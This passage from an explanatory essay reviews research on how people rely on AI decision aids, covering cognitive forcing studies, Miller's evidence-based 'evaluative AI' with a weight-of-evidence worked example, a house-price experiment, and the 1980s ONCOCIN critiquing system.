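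Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the differences were small. On five-point scales, average trust was 3.72 with cognitive forcing and 3.91 with immediate advice, and willingness to use the system often was 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant. People did find the system significantly more complex with cognitive forcing (2.95 compared with 2.64). People who trusted and liked a system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is stronger evidence of a conflict between what people prefer and what helps them perform well.

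The benefits were also uneven. People who enjoy mental effort, as measured by a short questionnaire on "need for cognition", made the complete decision correctly 11% of the time when the AI was wrong, up from 2% with immediate advice. Among the others, the rate rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. In a hospital, such a design might most help the doctors who already tend to think hard.

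### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, whose review had brought the social sciences into the field, thought cognitive forcing did not solve the basic problem. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023), he describes two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always gives an opinion about the right answer, even when unsure, and then the reasons for it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. Miller compares existing AI advice to Bluster and argues that cognitive forcing only makes Bluster pause before speaking. Only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, but this preference is weak evidence about which friend would lead to better decisions.

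Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". In his example, a program for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three and lets the doctor choose which to examine. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the program lists the findings that support it, such as bleeding and scarring, and those that count against it, such as an asymmetric shape and itching.

He based this on research into how experts decide. In one study of anesthesiology residents, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The residents who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

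Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a finding *x*, it is

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

The fraction compares how likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it.

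For instance, a patient might have Covid, flu or pneumonia, all equally likely at first, and report a sudden illness and a loss of smell. With invented figures for how common these symptoms are, and natural logarithms, the weights are:

| | Covid | Flu | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients who lose their sense of smell** | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| **Patients who fall ill suddenly** | 20% | 80% | 20% |
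| **Weight of evidence from loss of smell** | +1.6 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| **Weight of evidence from sudden illness** | −0.9 | +1.4 | −0.9 |
| **Total** | +0.7 | +0.3 | −2.0 |

The first weight for Covid is about 1.6, the natural logarithm of 5, because 50% is five times the 10% average for the other two diseases. Adding the weights treats the symptoms as independent, which is a simplification.

A recommendation program would report Covid, because it has the highest total. The full table also shows that flu is close behind and that one symptom counts against each. If the doctor knows that this patient lost her sense of smell years ago, she can ignore that row, and flu then leads with +1.4. In Le and colleagues' formula for a human decision, ignoring the row means multiplying its weight by zero.

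In their main experiment, 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction. The AI's prediction was wrong for half the houses. The Brier score in the table measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth, so lower is better.

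| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brier score** | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| **Agreed with the AI when it was wrong** | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| **Disagreed with the AI when it was right** | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| **Average time in minutes** | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Participants who saw evidence for all three prices had the best Brier score, a small but significant improvement, and took no longer. They agreed with the AI's wrong predictions much less often, and their disagreement with its right ones increased by a smaller amount. But no group saw both this evidence and the AI's prediction, so the experiment can't show whether people benefited from the extra evidence or from not seeing a recommendation.

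Evidence can also mislead people even when the system recommends nothing. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices. For one house, the evidence strongly favored a medium price, but the true price was high. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium.

Later results are mixed too. A 2026 experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which people saw arguments for and against an AI's answer, gave some support to Miller's view, but it had only about 25 people per group. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the underlying evidence said they were less willing to rely on the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations said they were more willing. This may only mean that skeptical people look at evidence. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) concluded that explanations and similar aids had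 rarely helped people and AI complement each other as researchers expected.

### ONCOCIN's critiques

Commenting on the user's own idea is an old approach. From May 1981, doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic used ONCOCIN, a successor to MYCIN that recommended chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment programs. Doctors could change the recommended dose but had to justify the change. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, they complained about having to justify even trivial changes, such as rounding a dose to suit a different pill size. The cancer specialists on the team then defined a range for each drug within which doctors could change the dose without justifying it.

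Curt Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe went further in 1983 with a version that critiqued the doctor's treatment plan and gave advice only when asked. It compared the doctor's plan with the program's and explained any disagreement. Around the same time, Gregory Cooper, who later helped design INSITE, built NESTOR, which critiqued a user's diagnoses of calcium disorders (*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*).

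Like one of the cognitive forcing designs, ONCOCIN's critiques required the doctor to decide first. They also kept the explanation short, because only disagreements needed discussion. However, the critiques were based on the program's own preferred plan, whereas Miller wants a system to give evidence for and against every option. Comparing the two plans also can't reveal a mistake that appears in both.

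ONCOCIN's developers learned that doctors would tolerate little extra work. They had never put MYCIN into routine use, partly because a consultation could take 30 minutes or more. ONCOCIN took five to seven minutes and replaced a paper form that doctors had to fill in anyway. Cognitive forcing adds work. A doctor who had to wait 30 seconds before each of 40 daily decisions would spend 20 minutes a day waiting. Miller expects evaluative AI to require more mental effort than recommendations do, and concedes that people who ignore explanations might also ignore evidence.

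### When the AI is usually right

Making people more independent of an AI is harder to justify when it is much more accurate than they are. In the house-price experiment, the AI was wrong half the time, which favored any design that made people doubt it. Suppose people accepted the same shares of right and wrong predictions as in the experiment, but the AI was right 90% of the time. Out of 100 houses, people who saw evidence for all three prices would reject about six more right predictions than people who saw a recommendation, and only about two more wrong ones. The recommendation would be the better design once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then found the right price.

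Fok and Weld think this shows a flaw in the usual definition of appropriate reliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible, but under the usual definition it is overreliance whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. They propose judging reliance by what the person could have expected beforehand. By that standard, two identical loan applications should get the same decision, even if one borrower later repaid and the other defaulted.

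Miller recommends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. Fok and Weld suggest that even the tendency of explanations to make people trust an AI could be useful when the law requires a human decision but the AI is more accurate.
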